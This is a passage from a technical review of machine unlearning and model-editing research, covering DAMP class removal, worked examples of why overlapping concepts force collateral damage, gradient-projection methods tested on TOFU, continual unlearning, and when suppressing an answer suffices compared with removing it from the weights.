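*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) shows that accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a model has lost its knowledge of a class. One of the paper's comparison methods, logit masking, sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity and changes no weights, so it removes none of that knowledge. Yet a masked ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had 0 percent accuracy on the forgotten class and 86.8 percent on the others, slightly better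 than the 86.0 percent of a model retrained without the class.

Their own method, DAMP, changes how each layer responds to the forgotten class:

1. Average the inputs to the layer for each class.
2. Take the forgotten class's average and subtract the part that is a combination of the retained classes' averages. Scale what remains to length 1 and call it q.
3. Replace the layer's weights W with W − α(Wq)qᵀ, the input-side edit described earlier.

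Suppose the retained averages are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0) and the forgotten one is (2, 1, 2). Combinations of the retained averages can produce any vector whose third entry is zero, so q = (0, 0, 1). With α = 1, the third entry no longer affects the layer's output. The output for the retained averages stays the same, but it may change for individual images that differ from their class's average.

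The strength α grows with depth and with how well a probe can tell the forgotten class from the rest. If the probe is right 90 percent of the time at the third of five stages, α is (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 3/5, or 0.48. Early layers, whose features many classes share, therefore change less.

On the same CIFAR-10 task, DAMP had 0 percent accuracy on the forgotten class and 86.2 percent on the others. In a smaller five-layer network, DAMP also produced internal activations closer to those of a retrained model than other methods did.

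For a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, however, Hatami and colleagues added 3 to every strength α given by the formula. With α between 3 and 4, the layer multiplies the component along q by a number between −2 and −3. This reverses and amplifies the component instead of removing it, so later layers could still use the information.

DAMP's worst result came from removing ten Tiny ImageNet classes at once from the five-layer network. Accuracy on the other 190 classes fell from 54.8 to 34.7 percent, while a retrained model reached 54.7 percent.

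### When concepts overlap

Some damage is unavoidable when the input to be forgotten is a combination of inputs to be preserved. If c = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂, then any weight change M gives

Mc = a₁Mp₁ + a₂Mp₂

so M cannot change the output for c without changing the output for p₁ or p₂.

In the earlier landmark example, the Eiffel Tower's key, (3, 1), is twice Notre-Dame's key, (3, 0), minus the Louvre's key, (3, −1). The change at the Eiffel Tower must therefore equal twice the change at Notre-Dame minus the change at the Louvre. The ROME edit left the Louvre unchanged, so it had to apply 50 percent of the Eiffel Tower's change to Notre-Dame. The thresholded projection applied 34 percent to Notre-Dame and −32 percent to the Louvre, which satisfies the same equation.

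For a particular editing formula, one can calculate the damage exactly. A common way to erase a concept from an image generator is to redirect its vector c to a replacement and penalise changes to the outputs for preserved vectors p. If r is the requested change in output, the weight change is

M = r(N⁻¹c)ᵀ, where N = ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ

A preserved vector p then receives a fraction of the change made at c. This fraction has the same form as ROME's leakage, with N in place of C:

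|pᵀN⁻¹c| / |cᵀN⁻¹c|

If this overlap is at least λ, the output for p must move at least λ times as far as the output for c. When the Eiffel Tower is the target and the other two landmarks are preserved, N is a diagonal matrix with entries 27 and 2. The target's output moves five-sixths of the requested change. Notre-Dame's output moves 40 percent as much in the same direction, and the Louvre's moves 20 percent as much in the opposite direction.

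This overlap differs from cosine similarity. If Notre-Dame were the only preserved landmark, the overlap would be zero even though its key and the Eiffel Tower's have a cosine of 0.95, because the edit could use the second axis, where Notre-Dame's key has no component. The damage arises because the preserved vectors together leave no free direction.

The same limit may explain DAMP's poor result on Tiny ImageNet. The final layer of the five-layer network receives only 128 numbers, and the averages of 190 retained classes probably span all 128 dimensions, which would leave no direction that belongs to the forgotten classes alone. ResNet-18's final layer receives 512 numbers, and on the same task its accuracy on retained classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.1 percent.

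### Keeping forgetting away from retained data

Language-model unlearning usually changes many matrices over many training steps, so researchers often look for overlap between gradients. The simplest method trains the model to do worse on the material it should forget. *UNO* (2025) points out that this can also delete knowledge the model should keep if the forgetting gradient overlaps with the gradient on retained data.

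In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove the part of the forgetting step that overlaps with the gradients of retained examples. A small step changes the loss on a retained example by approximately the dot product of the step and that example's gradient, so the loss stays the same, to first order, only if the two are perpendicular. For example, if the retained gradient is (1, 0) and the forgetting step is (3, 4), the step raises the retained loss by about 3. Removing the overlapping part leaves (0, 4), which has no first-order effect on the retained loss and keeps 64 percent of the original squared length.

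Zhou and colleagues estimate the retained gradients from small batches, and they define "perpendicular" to account for Adam's rescaling of each weight. The guarantee holds only for the examples in the batch and for small steps.

The projection was tested on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. NPO and SimNPO are training objectives that make the answers to be forgotten less likely. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained to forget 5 percent of these authors. Extraction strength measures how easily the model reproduces an answer.

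| Model | Extraction strength, forgotten authors | Extraction strength, retained authors | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 0.887 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| SimNPO | 0.247 | 0.607 | 0.634 |
| SimNPO with projection | 0.109 | 0.798 | 0.667 |
| NPO | 0.060 | 0.145 | 0.483 |
| NPO with projection | 0.063 | 0.133 | 0.433 |
| Never trained on the authors | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.659 |

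On all three measures, the projection improved SimNPO but made NPO slightly worse. NPO had already removed most of the model's knowledge about the retained authors.

Knowledge from pretraining may be harder to separate than invented facts added by fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr 7B, which scored 44.5 percent on a multiple-choice test of it. An objective called WGA lowered this score to 24.6 percent, about chance, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell to about chance, from 58.5 to 25.5 percent. With the projection, MMLU stayed at 55.0 percent, but the hazardous-knowledge score fell only to 38.2 percent.

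A later request to forget can also undo an earlier one. Hatami and colleagues used SalUn to make the five-layer network forget two classes in turn. Afterwards, accuracy was zero on the second class but averaged 45.7 percent over both, so accuracy on the first had returned to about 91 percent.

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. After each unlearning request, they store the main directions of the inputs that the forgotten text produces at each layer, as the columns of a matrix V. They replace each later gradient G with G(I − VVᵀ). This resembles AlphaEdit's null-space projection, but the protected inputs come from text the model has already forgotten.

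If the projections are exact and all the inputs that a forgotten example produces lie in the protected directions, later updates of any size cannot change the first layer's output for that example. The second layer then receives the same input as before, so its output stays the same too, and so on up to the final prediction. In the experiments this held only approximately, because Belieni and colleagues stored at most 256 directions per request and the optimiser altered the updates after the projection. Paraphrases of the forgotten text can also produce inputs outside the protected directions.

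Belieni and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to forget ten TOFU authors in five requests. With plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forgotten text, general usefulness fell from 0.599 to 0.159. With the projection it fell only to 0.461, but the model also reproduced more of the forgotten answers, scoring 0.63 on a memorisation measure, compared with 0.30 without the projection. The 0.30 is weak evidence of better forgetting because that model was badly damaged. With NPO, the projection raised usefulness from 0.496 to 0.532 and lowered memorisation from 0.63 to 0.56. Belieni and colleagues did not test relearning or extraction attacks, so their results show that the forgotten answers became less likely, but not that the knowledge was removed from the weights.

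### Spreading too far or not far enough

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared how far the effects of editing and unlearning spread to related facts in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. GPT-4o arranged facts about economics, physics, history and biology into hierarchies, from broad concepts down to specific cases. Luo and colleagues changed facts at each level, then tested related ones. The table shows how often they observed four kinds of failure in open-ended answers.

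| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old answer survives | 20% | 35% |
| The change spreads to related facts it should not affect | 35% | 15% |
| Related facts contradict the change | 30% | 12% |
| Performance on unrelated tasks falls | 18% | 10% |

Editing tended to spread too far, while unlearning did not spread far enough. This may be partly because the unlearning method changed less. In multiple-choice tests, unlearning reached at most about 30 percent accuracy on the changed facts, while editing reached 50 to 60 percent in economics.

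Because the comparison used only one method of each kind, its results may reflect AlphaEdit and ReLearn more than editing and unlearning in general. Luo and colleagues also set up ReLearn to replace facts instead of erasing them. Some of their runs used up to 10,000 training examples, a scale at which AlphaEdit broke down in other studies. It is also unclear where editing spreads most, because the paper gives the upper levels of the hierarchy in its introduction and the lower ones in its results section.

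Both kinds of change left contradictions. A model could give the new answer when asked which country Paris is in, but the old answer when asked for the capital of France. Meng and colleagues had noted the same limitation in ROME. A test of forgetting should therefore include reversed questions as well as paraphrases.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression is sometimes all a developer wants. A company that wants its chatbot to stop using a slur does not need to remove the word from the weights, and removing it could do harm, because the model needs to know the word to recognise it in a user's message. If the company runs the model on its own servers, users can send prompts but cannot train probes or change weights, so the edit has to withstand other prompts but not relearning.

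Suppression can also do less damage than removal. Logit masking did almost no harm to the image classifiers, while removing information that overlaps with other knowledge can make damage elsewhere unavoidable. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a language-model method that leaves the pretrained weights untouched and puts the change in an added component, which a developer can remove if it causes problems.

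The case for suppression is much weaker when a company publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. Anyone with the weights can remove an added component or retrain the model on a few of the suppressed facts. Suppression may also fail to meet a legal duty to erase personal data, since the data could still be in the weights.

Even users who can only send prompts may be able to detect a suppressed answer. In Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice basketball test, the model chose the right option less often than chance would predict. A user who asked such a model the same question several times could work out which option it was avoiding.
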